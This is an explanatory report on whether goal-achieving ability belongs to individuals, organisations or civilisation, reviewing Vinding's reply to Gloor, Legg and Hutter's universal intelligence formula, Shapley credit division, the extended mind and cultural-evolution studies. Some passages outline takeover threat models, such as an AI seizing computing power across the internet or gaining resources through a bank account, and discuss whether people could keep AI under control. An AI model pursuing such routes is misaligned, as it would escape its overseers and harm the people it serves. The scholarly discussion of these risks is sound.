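# Individuals, Organisations or Civilisation: Which Unit Should Goal-Achieving Ability Be Measured In?

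## The claim that civilisation is the right unit

Goal-achieving ability is how well a system brings about a wide range of outcomes. Many people who ask whether machines will become more intelligent than humans mean this by "intelligence", and they usually compare one machine with one person. Some writers object to this comparison because people do most things with the help of other people, tools, written knowledge and institutions. On this view, the ability belongs mostly to civilisation as a whole, which is already far more capable than any person.

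The unit in dispute is the system whose ability is measured, which may be a person, a machine, an organisation such as a company or a laboratory, or civilisation as a whole. Choosing a unit means deciding what belongs to the system and what counts as its surroundings. A woman alone in a field cannot speak to her brother on another continent. If the system also includes her telephone, the cable network and the power stations, it can connect the two of them in seconds, although her brain has not changed. This choice affects whether superintelligence lies in the future or already exists, and how plausible it is that one machine could outgrow everything around it.

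### Vinding's reply to Gloor

The clearest version of the claim for civilisation is a reply to Lukas Gloor's essay *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016). Gloor defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and inferred that the agents with the most of it relative to others are the most likely to shape the future. Humans, as the most intelligent animals, prevail over the others whenever interests conflict. Gloor saw no reason to think that humans had reached the maximum, and he could not rule out that an AI that helped improve itself would go from below human level to far above it in less than a year. He therefore argued that people who want to improve the future should concentrate on what goals such systems will have.

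Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who shares Gloor's concern with reducing suffering, answered the essay paragraph by paragraph in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He argued that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as Gloor defined it, then human intelligence depends heavily on the state of human technology and culture, such as how fast aircraft fly or how efficient power stations are. Gloor had used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "superintelligence" for systems vastly smarter than human experts in virtually all respects. Vinding replied that if "smarter" means "better able to achieve goals", people have been building such systems for a long time. The economy does things that no single expert could ever accomplish, and humans combined with their technology are "vastly more capable than any human expert alone".

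Turning to the fear of a takeover, Vinding thought it "highly unlikely that a single, powerful machine could ever overtake" the "human-machine civilization", by which he meant all people together with their tools, software, knowledge and institutions, taken as one system. Even a machine that reasoned much better than any human would still be surrounded by technology that humans had designed, controlled and used for their own ends. He wrote that Gloor's reasoning gave no support for rating the chance that a self-improving AI overpowers civilisation above about one in a thousand.

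Vinding doubted that the goals of one machine, or a small set of AI systems, would determine everything for everyone else. He still accepted that computers already beat humans by a wide margin at many mental tasks, arithmetic being the oldest example. He also found it very plausible that what we would readily recognise as biological humans will not mostly control the future, and he wanted people to take improbable dangers seriously, in proportion to other dangers.

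### What the words mean

Gloor's definition of intelligence goes back to the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), who gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and their own field in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* and looked for common features. On their reading, intelligence is a property of an individual agent interacting with its environment, is related to the agent's success at some goal, and depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They left out learning and understanding because they took them to be implied, since an agent without them would not succeed in many environments. They have also given the definition a mathematical form.

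Cognitive ability is narrower than goal-achieving ability and covers skill at mental tasks such as reasoning, learning and planning. Many of the collected definitions of intelligence refer only to cognitive ability, and Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's consists of just those two words. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which makes it one part of goal-achieving ability.

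Vinding used a thought experiment to distinguish IQ from the ability to achieve goals. Suppose everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would drive no faster, and there would be no more energy to use than the day before. People might improve their machines more quickly from then on, but their ability to achieve goals would not jump overnight as their IQ had. Gloor had already partly distinguished intelligence from IQ, since he would not call a person with a high IQ very intelligent overall if they were overconfident or lacked willpower. Vinding considered this a small step because it still concerned only a single mind or computer and left out culture and technology.

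He suspected that much of the argument about superintelligence is persuasive because it switches between the two senses. A writer defines intelligence broadly, as the ability to achieve goals, and then gives reasons to think that machines will surpass humans at mental tasks. The reader concludes that machines will surpass humans at achieving goals in general, which is a further claim that needs its own reasons.

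Legg and Hutter's sentence also contains the word "agent", which has a weak sense and a strong one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of AI agents that organisations build for themselves, includes a model by Bommarito and colleagues. In that model, minimal agency, which is the weak sense, requires a goal, some perception of the environment and some power to act on it. A thermostat arguably meets this definition. Arguments about who will control the future need the strong sense, in which an agent is a system whose behaviour is well explained by goals that it pursues coherently. Most people meet this stronger definition most of the time, but it is much less obvious that a company or a civilisation does.

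A superintelligence is a system far more capable than humans across nearly all domains, but writers differ over whom they mean by "humans". The baseline is the person, group or civilisation with which they compare the system. Gloor's baseline was the human expert. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for a system roughly as intelligent as a single human of median ability, and "artificial superintelligence" for one that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.

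The last of the basic terms, "intelligence explosion", is also the oldest. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than any human can, and there would "unquestionably" be an explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

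Good's baseline is one man, perhaps the cleverest who ever lived, rather than a laboratory or an industry. Later writers often describe an intelligence explosion without this baseline. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, defined it as AI quickly developing more advanced AI, which develops more advanced AI in turn, faster and better each time, until capabilities grow explosively and beyond human comprehension. This is a strong form of recursive self-improvement, in which a system's gains in ability speed up its next gains. The term "intelligence explosion" has also reached the general press. In August 2026, Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* that leading AI developers believed machines were beginning to accelerate their own evolution, and wrote of "the opening stages" of an intelligence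 explosion.

### From Good to the present

I. J. Good published his argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Two years later the software engineer Ramez Naam wrote that greater-than-human intelligences already exist, as groups of people who work together electronically, supported by software and huge stores of knowledge. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he later judged a sudden takeoff unlikely even if somebody built a strong AI.

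Vinding took up Naam's argument in his book *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016), and later posted an excerpt as *When Machines Improve Machines*. In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet placed human intelligence largely outside the brain, according to the essay's summary as quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, responded on 6 December 2017 with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. Vinding's critique of Gloor followed in 2018. The most recent prominent statement is *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a 2026 essay in *Science* in which Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas describe human intelligence as already collective.

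### Three questions inside one claim

When Vinding says that ability belongs to civilisation, he is answering at least three questions at once:

1. Where does ability come from?

2. With what should people compare a machine when they call it superhuman?

3. What has to grow for capability to explode?

Where ability comes from is a question about causes, namely how much of what a person can do is due to their own brain and how much to what other people have taught, written down and built. The physicist Seth Lloyd (2019) argued in *Communal Intelligence* that humans are effective because of their communal intelligence, which rests on language, and that individual intelligence is not what sets them apart. Researchers could settle this question by studying only humans, without considering machines.

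The right comparison for a machine depends on its purpose. An employer who wonders whether software can take over an accountant's work needs to compare it with an accountant. Someone worried that a machine might seize power has to compare it with everything that could resist, including armies, companies and the other machines people can use. Both comparisons can be right for the same machine, which may be superhuman by the employer's standard and far from superhuman by the other.

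Good thought that an intelligence explosion required only that machines become better than people at designing machines. Vinding argued that even with a million times as many agents writing better software, hardware production and energy would soon limit progress, so asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can.

Vinding's answer each time is the whole system, and the answers fit together. If people owe most of their powers to the tools and knowledge around them, it seems natural to compare a machine with people who have those tools, and to expect that the tools must improve together. But accepting the first answer doesn't require accepting the other two. Someone who thinks nearly all human ability comes from culture might also think a machine could absorb much of that culture by reading, and so may still fear a single machine. Someone else might credit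 the individual brain with most human achievement, yet doubt that ability can grow explosively while mines and chip factories run at their usual pace.

The published positions are mixed in this way. Evans and colleagues call human intelligence "a collective property, not an individual one", which is close to Vinding's view of where ability comes from. But they conclude that an intelligence explosion is "already here", and expect it to continue as billions of people interact with even more AI agents. Vinding considered a similar mixture of people and machines and saw gradual growth. MIRI compared whole civilisations when defending the possibility of rapid gains against Chollet, and observed that the world of 2017 could be said to have "magic" from the standpoint of 1517. Genewein and colleagues measure superintelligence against large collectives of experts, a far higher standard than Good's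 clever man, but still hold that nobody can rule out a continuing acceleration of AI progress.

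## Measuring ability when the boundary can move

To compare people, machines and civilisations, we need a measure that applies to all of them. IQ is unsuitable because it ranks people against other people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that definition into a formula. They wanted it to cover humans, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies.

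### Legg and Hutter's formula

The formula describes an agent and an environment that take turns sending each other signals. The agent sends actions, and the environment sends back observations and a reward, a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. But different environments reward different things, so this goal can stand for winning a game, solving a puzzle or nearly anything else.

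In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The player is the agent, and the system that tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are heavily biased, another guess may be better, and a capable player will notice this after enough rounds and switch.

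Success at one game does not show general ability, so Legg and Hutter add up the agent's results across all environments, giving some environments more weight than others:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
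- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
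- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means that the results for all the environments are added together.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and nobody can weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but few people would call that the intelligent answer. With these weights, an agent that looks for simple patterns scores better on average.

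IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence by this measure. It plays chess extremely well but can do nothing else, and chess is a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight. A crude program that records which action has produced the most reward after each observation would score higher, because it could exploit simple patterns in many environments.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments instead, and Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, so changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for very capable agents, but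 they had no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomed the idea of relating intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments, but rejected using Occam's razor to justify the formula.

### A person with a calculator

The formula also requires dividing everything into an agent, π, and its environment, μ, but it does not determine where to draw the line. Legg and Hutter put no limits on the agent's internal workings, and they thought their definition applied to any system that can exchange information to achieve goals. Such a system could be a person, a person holding a telephone or a whole company. When they discussed human intelligence, however, they drew the line around the individual and counted culture as part of the environment.

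Where the boundary is drawn can change the result a great deal. Suppose there are only two tasks. Continuing a simple pattern has a complexity of 2 bits, so its weight is 1/4, and multiplying large numbers has a complexity of 3 bits, so its weight is 1/8. (Real tasks would take far more bits to describe and have far smaller weights.) Without tools, a woman scores 0.8 on the patterns and 0.1 on the multiplication. With a calculator, her multiplication score rises to 0.9 and her pattern score stays at 0.8.

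| Agent | Patterns (weight 1/4) | Multiplication (weight 1/8) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2125 |
| Person and calculator | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3125 |

The agent's total is 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/8 without the calculator and 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.9 × 1/8 with it. Putting the calculator inside the boundary therefore raises the agent's ability by almost half.

If we count the calculator as part of the environment, the agent is the woman alone again. Pressing the keys is one of her actions, and the number on the display is one of her observations. She still scores 0.9, but in a different environment, which contains a calculator as well as the multiplication problems. A program that describes this environment has to describe the calculator too, so the program is longer and the environment's weight is smaller. If the calculator adds 3 bits, the weight falls from 1/8 to 1/64, and her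 0.9 adds only about 0.014 to her total.

She gets this 0.014 whether or not she owns a calculator, because the formula covers every environment, including those she will never be in. Buying a calculator moves her from one environment to another and leaves her universal intelligence unchanged. She solves the same number of problems under both ways of drawing the line, but where we draw it determines whether we attribute the improvement to her or to her surroundings.

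The same is true of machines. Two copies of a program have the same universal intelligence if the boundary includes only the program, even if one copy runs on a sealed computer and the other controls a power grid. The second copy could have more influence on the world. Gloor infers that the agents with the most goal-achieving ability are the most likely to shape the future. This inference has to account for such differences, and he added the words "all things considered".

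Legg and Hutter separate intelligence from success in any particular situation. In another of their examples, a man points to one ten-dollar note after another and asks the player "Yes or No?" The player gets the note after answering "yes" and loses it after answering "no", and soon learns to answer "yes" every time. The player does not know that the man will shoot anyone who says "yes" in the thirteenth round. Legg and Hutter argue that "yes" is still the most intelligent answer in that round, given what the player knows, although someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. So if the boundary includes only a mind, universal intelligence measures how well that mind learns and chooses, which is close to what this report calls cognitive ability.

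Real agents are also less separate from their surroundings than the formula assumes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter that no computer could run, has the highest possible universal intelligence. It exchanges signals with its environment but is not part of it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, pointed out that a real agent is a physical system within the world it acts on, made of parts that can change and can work against each other. People who drink coffee to stay alert and programs that rewrite their own code are acting on themselves as well as on their environment. The boundary between such agents and their environment can move during measurement.

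### Vinding's charge of equivocation

Vinding's complaint that people use "intelligence" in two senses is easier to assess if one sets out the argument he objects to in steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
2. Machines will become much better than humans at reasoning, learning and planning.
3. Therefore, machines will become much more intelligent than humans.
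4. The most intelligent agents are the most likely to shape the future.
5. Therefore, machines will probably shape the future.

Step 2 is about cognitive ability, so step 3 follows from it only if "intelligent" means cognitively able. But step 4 is about the ability to achieve goals, so the argument needs the extra premise that a gain in cognitive ability brings an equal gain in the ability to achieve goals. Vinding compared the switch between the two senses of "intelligent" to a "motte and bailey" argument, in which a speaker moves between a claim that is easy to defend and a much bolder one.

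His case of everyone waking up with an IQ of 200 is a counterexample to the missing premise, because only their cognitive ability has changed. Vinding added that most machines and energy technology already reach 15 to 40 percent of the highest efficiency physics allows, so their efficiency could double only once or twice before coming close to the limit. Even perfect engineers could get no more than about seven times as much out of the same energy. They could still build more machines or find better uses for them, but Vinding replied that building more also takes limited energy and equipment.

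He also noted that computing power had grown exponentially for decades while economic growth had stayed fairly stable or even declined slightly. This is good evidence that gains in cognitive ability need not bring equal gains elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about machines that are good at most mental tasks, because for most of that period computers were excellent at calculation and poor at nearly everything else.

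A natural reply is that cognition builds all the other inputs. People designed today's machines and power stations, and better minds would design better ones. Lukas Gloor and Tobias Baumann discussed this in a published conversation, which Vinding (2017) answered in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*. One argument in the conversation was that the whole point of cognitive ability is to make good use of potential tools. Another was that better tools increase the advantage of whoever is more intelligent than the competition, so a quick takeover by AI becomes more likely as technology advances. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *intelligence explosion*, a machine might turn cognitive ability into other resources, for example by seizing computing power across the internet, or by working out how proteins fold and using this knowledge to build tiny computers.

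Vinding accepted that thinking matters but objected to treating it as the one thing that controls everything else. A competent head on a body without arms or legs could not escape from a lion. Humans gained their advantage over lions through hands, voices and upright walking, as well as brains that can absorb culture. He also thought causes run in many directions, since better materials can lead to more energy, which leads to better knowledge and then to better materials again. He described the brain as a necessary part of a large set of tools, but insufficient by itself for nearly everything people want to do. He suggested that world GDP is a better measure of a randomly chosen person's ability to achieve goals than that person's IQ.

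The reply about cognition is right that better thinking leads to better tools. But the argument needs the stronger premise that a gain in cognitive ability will lead to an equal gain in other abilities. The reply shows only that some gain will follow after some time, which Vinding had already granted in his IQ example. So the disagreement is about how large the later gains would be and how soon they would come. That depends on things like how long it takes to build a factory, which we can't work out from a definition of intelligence.

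### Intelligence and techne

Two other critics, Jebari and Lundborg (2018), avoided the ambiguity in *The intelligence explosion revisited* by using "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technological artefacts. In the calculator example, the woman's intelligence is what she can do alone, and her techne includes what she can do with the calculator.

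They argued that human intelligence has not changed much over historical time, while human techne has improved considerably. Vinding noted that IQ scores rose significantly over the last century, but he too thought that the ability to achieve goals had grown much more. In both accounts, most of the difference between what people can do now and what they could do a thousand years ago comes from outside the individual brain.

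Jebari and Lundborg also claimed that techne differs more from person to person than intelligence does. They inferred that if machines overtook humans in techne, the transition would probably be prolonged rather than explosive. An improving machine would overtake people of similar ability at nearly the same time, but if their abilities varied widely, it would overtake the least able long before the most able. Jebari and Lundborg concluded that human organisations could control AI, and that people should work on ways to do so rather than assume it is impossible.

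The argument depends on how fast the machine improves, because a fast enough machine will soon pass even people whose abilities are far apart. A machine could perhaps gain techne quickly, because much of the difference in techne between two people comes from what they have access to, such as money, laboratories and skilled colleagues. A machine could gain much of this access as soon as somebody gave it a bank account and let it place orders. But people can refuse to give it access, which is one reason techne might be easier to control than intelligence.

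### Why ability often has no single location

If ability comes from people and tools together, there is often no single answer to how much of it belongs to each. Suppose, for example, that people alone can produce 10 units of something useful, machines alone can produce 30, and both together can produce 100.

One way to measure the machines' contribution is to remove them. Output falls from 100 to 10, so the machines contribute 90. Removing the people instead cuts output to 30, so the people contribute 70. Economists call these figures marginal contributions. They add up to 160, more than the total output of 100, because 60 units require both people and machines and are lost when either is removed. Counting only what each can produce alone gives 10 for the people and 30 for the machines, which leaves out those same 60 units.

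The Shapley value divides a group's total output among its members without counting anything twice. Each member's share is the increase in output when they join the group, averaged over all the possible orders in which members could join one at a time. If the people join first, they add 10, and the machines then add 90. If the machines join first, they add 30, and the people then add 70. The people's share is therefore the average of 10 and 70, which is 40, and the machines' share is the average of 90 and 30, which is 60. With only two members, this is the same as giving each what it can produce alone plus half of the 60 units that need both.

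Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two members who always add the same amount get the same share.
- A member who never adds anything gets nothing.
- If the group does two separate projects, a member's share of the combined output is the sum of that member's shares in each.

These are sensible conditions for dividing credit or money, but the result still depends on what counts as a member. Suppose we count the computers and their electricity supply as two members, neither of which can produce anything without the other. There are now six possible orders. The people add 70 in the two orders where they come last and 10 in the other four, so their share falls from 40 to 30, although they do the same work as before. The computers and the electricity supply get 35 each.

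So the Shapley value does not reveal where the ability is. The 90 measures how much people would lose if the machines broke down, and the 30 measures how well the machines could manage without people. Someone who has to divide a payment might use the 40 and the 60, after deciding whom to include. For a real civilisation, the figures for people or machines alone would be mostly guesswork, because billions of people could not survive without any tools, and today's machines depend on people to supply and repair them.

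### Flint's optimising systems

Alex Flint proposed a way to describe goal-directed behaviour that does not require a line between agent and environment. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), he defined an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and continues to do so despite disturbances along the way. The system includes both the thing that optimises and the thing it changes.

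In one example, Flint imagines a group of people building a house inside a closed chamber with food, lighting, power, building materials and a blueprint. This system tends towards a state in which the house matches the blueprint. If somebody comes in at night and removes a wall, the builders put up a new one the next day. But if somebody destroys the materials beyond repair, the system no longer moves towards its target. By contrast, billiard balls rolling around a table are not an optimising system, because moving one ball is likely to change where they all come to rest.

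Flint described three ways in which optimising systems differ:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can recover from, and how large they can be. A ball rolling down into a valley is somewhat robust, since it reaches the bottom from many starting points. Adding a robot that wants the ball at the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier.
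- **Duality** is how clearly one can separate the part that optimises from the part that it changes. A robot moving a vase is a clear case. A tree is not, because it grows towards its full size without any one part directing the growth.
- **Retargetability** is how easily a tiny change can give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot put the vase somewhere else. To make a tree grow leaves of a different shape, someone would have to change the DNA in all of its cells at once.

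Before Flint, Yudkowsky defined optimisation as a process that leads to outcomes which an agent prefers and which would be unlikely to happen by themselves. Daniel Filan asked whether this would make a person's liver an optimiser for making money, since the person could not make money without it. Flint replied that, under his definition, the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimising system, and that the question of whether the liver is the part doing the optimising does not in general have an answer. He compared it to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

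We can treat the calculator in the same way. The system is a room containing a woman, a calculator and a pile of multiplication problems. We can observe how reliably correct answers end up on paper, and how that changes when someone takes the batteries out of the calculator, without deciding whether the calculator is part of the woman.

With Flint's approach, one still has to decide what goes into the room or the chamber, because the builders can finish their house only if their food and power are in there with them. One also has to decide which states count as targets. This is easy for a house with a blueprint, but civilisation has no blueprint and no single goal. Legg and Hutter's formula would give a single number that could rank a person, a machine and a company, if anyone could calculate it, but Flint's approach does not. His definition has not become standard either. *Defining optimization*,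 a description of open research problems, states that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, although people tend to feel that they know one when they see it.

Retargetability is still useful for thinking about civilisation, because one can ask whether a small change to one part could turn the whole towards different ends, even if there may be no useful answer to which part has the ability, as with the tree. Redirecting civilisation would require changing a great many people and machines at once if it is like the tree, but perhaps only a few important computers if it is more like the robot. Knowing that ability is spread across the whole of civilisation does not settle which of these is true.

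### Choosing a boundary for a question

The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins argued that researchers should let the unit depend on what they are studying. The individual is sometimes the right unit, but a whole person can also be too large, and a boundary at the skin can cut through interactions that matter. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh found it useful to treat the bridge of a ship or the cockpit of an airliner as one unit, because they define a cognitive process by how its parts work together, wherever those parts are. Some philosophers go further and count a notebook as part of its owner's mind, but researchers need not accept this view to include the notebook when measuring what its owner can do.

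This suggests that a tool belongs inside the boundary if the system would still have it in the situation the question is about. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands multiplication should leave the calculator out. An employer who gives every clerk a calculator should include it, and compare any machine with a clerk who has one. If the employer then wants to know whether a machine could do the clerk's job, they can reasonably take the machine's electricity for granted. But someone asking whether the machine could defeat the people who run the power stations cannot, because those people could cut the electricity off.

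## The individual: what brains contribute and what culture contributes

A person is the smallest unit in this dispute, and even a person's boundary is contested. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known argument that part of the mind can lie outside the body.

### Otto's notebook

In a thought experiment by Clark and Chalmers, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory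 does for her. If he had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked there instead, although nothing inside his head would be different.

Clark and Chalmers did not think every notebook is part of its owner's mind. They counted Otto's because he rarely acts without consulting it, can easily find what he needs in it, and trusts what he finds. He also accepted each entry as true when he wrote it, though they were less sure that this mattered. In 1998 they expected the internet to fail several of these tests for most people.

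Clark and Chalmers applied similar reasoning to thinking. In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Pressing a button to turn a shape takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, whereas imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. If the turning happened in the head, everyone would call it thinking, so Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to call it something else when it happens on a screen.

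Adams and Aizawa replied in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that being connected to a mind does not make something part of that mind. They illustrated this with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is "coupled to the mathematician". Nerve cells, similarly, make muscles contract but are not part of them. Showing that the notebook is part of Otto's mind would require knowing what makes a process mental, and Adams and Aizawa admitted that psychology has no established theory of this.

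Adams and Aizawa proposed that mental states must have some meaning independent of social convention. The ink in Otto's notebook refers to a street only because people have agreed what such marks mean. Clark objected that someone can think by imagining overlapping circles that stand for sets, and the meaning of those circles is also conventional. Adams and Aizawa replied that the convention explains what circles on paper mean, but not how the mental image gets its meaning. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defended the extended mind against both of Adams and Aizawa's main criticisms.

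Both sides can agree that Otto would not find the museum without his notebook, and that people rely heavily on things outside their heads. They disagree about whether to call the notebook part of his mind, but neither answer changes what he can do or why he can do it. So the dispute settles little about where ability comes from, and it does not settle what machines should be compared with or what would have to grow for capability to explode.

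Clark and Chalmers offer a sensible test for where to draw the boundary: whether a tool is reliably there when its owner needs it. They were not worried that a thief could take Otto's notebook, because a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. That is reasonable when the question is what Otto believes, but not when it is whether a hostile machine could separate people from their tools. Their test would also include far from all of civilisation, since nobody consults and trusts all the world's libraries as Otto does his notebook.

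### Children and apes

Clark and Chalmers suggested that language may have contributed as much as changes in the brain to the recent growth of human thought. Researchers can investigate this by comparing humans with other apes. Human brains are about three times as large as those of other great apes, and a larger brain may be better at everything, including memory, learning and planning. Alternatively, humans may have a special talent for learning from each other and owe most of their other skills to that.

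*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested these explanations on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. If bigger brains are better at everything, the children should do better than the apes at all kinds of tasks. If the difference is social learning, children too young for school should do better only at social tasks.

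In the physical tasks, participants had to keep track of a hidden reward as it moved, judge which of two amounts was larger, or use a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution they had just seen, follow someone's gaze, or work out what a person was trying and failing to do. The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68 percent of the physical trials right, and the orangutans about 59 percent. On the social trials, the children got about 74 percent right and the two ape species only 33 to 36 percent. The chimpanzees were better than the children at using the stick but worse at most tasks that required understanding causes.

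This is good evidence that two-year-olds' advantage over apes varies by task. It is weaker evidence about adults, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children still had most of their development ahead of them. The children had also been talking for about a year, and having a human experimenter may have helped them in the social tasks. The tests may also miss important differences. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012), 18 macaques and baboons did largely as well as the apes on the same tests.

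Even if we accept the results as they stand, they leave a role for brains as well as culture. The apes had grown up in close contact with people who fed and cared for them, yet they did not develop the children's social skills. Children learn so well from others because of the brains they are born with, and this ability to absorb culture may be the human brain's most important advantage.

### Children raised without culture

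Herrmann and colleagues expected that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few of the mental skills that set humans apart. Chollet used the same idea to argue against the intelligence explosion. In a passage quoted in MIRI's reply, he wrote that children who grow up in the wild from early childhood effectively become animals, and cannot learn language when they return to civilisation. He concluded that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a smart person does today.

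In the reply, Yudkowsky compared this with eyesight. The part of the brain that handles vision does not develop properly without visual input in childhood. That may be true even if genes specify most of how the brain sees, because light was always present as the brain evolved. Children have likewise always grown up among other people, so evolution did not favour brains that could develop without them. Yudkowsky inferred that feral children cannot be used to judge how much of human ability is stored in culture. He added that engineers might build a machine without this dependence, as they did with AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go without studying human games.

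He is right that needing something is different from getting most of one's ability from it. The evidence about feral children is also poor, as Chollet partly acknowledged by calling it scarce. These children have usually suffered hunger and neglect as well as isolation, so it is hard to tell which harmed them.

But the comparison with eyesight fits some parts of culture better than others. A child needs to hear people speak to develop normally, and this may be like needing light for sight to develop. Children also learn multiplication, writing and the germ theory of disease, which took many people many generations to work out. A healthy child in a loving family 20,000 years ago would have learned to talk but could not have learned any of these. Feral children are evidence about the need to hear speech, whereas the claim that ability belongs to civilisation rests mostly on our dependence on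 knowledge built up over generations.

### Tasmania and the size of groups

If people build up knowledge over generations, larger groups might build up more of it. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich used this idea to explain what he took to be a decline in technology in Tasmania. According to the International Cognition and Culture Institute's *Article for December* (2016), the supposed decline lasted from the start of the Holocene, nearly 12,000 years ago, until Europeans arrived. Around the start of that period, rising seas cut the Tasmanians off from mainland Australia and left them with far fewer people to learn from.

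In Henrich's model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most of them do it slightly worse, but a few happen to do it better. The more people try, the more likely it is that at least one of them surpasses the original. The textbook chapter *Demography* describes the copying with two numbers: α is how far a typical copy falls short, and σ is how much the copies vary. With the distribution of copies that Henrich used, the best of N learners can be expected to surpass the original if

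σ × (ln N + 0.577) > α

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. Suppose that σ is 1. If a typical copy falls short by 5 units, the group needs 84 learners to keep improving. If it falls short by 7 units, the group needs 616. A skill that is only somewhat harder to copy therefore needs a group about seven times as large. When a group shrinks below the threshold, the best person in each generation tends to be worse than the best in the one before, and the skill gradually declines.

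Vaesen, Collard and colleagues rejected this account of prehistory in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). According to Leiden University's summary, *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), they found no archaeological evidence that population size directly affects how quickly a society innovates, and they argued that the Tasmanian record does not fit the model's predictions. The Tasmanians did stop making simple bone tools, but a review of the archaeology cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* found that they were then making more complex things, such as stone tools, clothes and canoes.

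Experiments have not settled the matter either. In 2013 the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and his colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video about making an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried to draw one in a computer game that scored the design, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The game had 15 rounds, and after each one the students saw their teammates' designs and scores. By the end, players in groups of 8 and 16 had matched or beaten the designs in the video. The groups of 16 did about as well as the groups of 8, so the benefit of size may level off.

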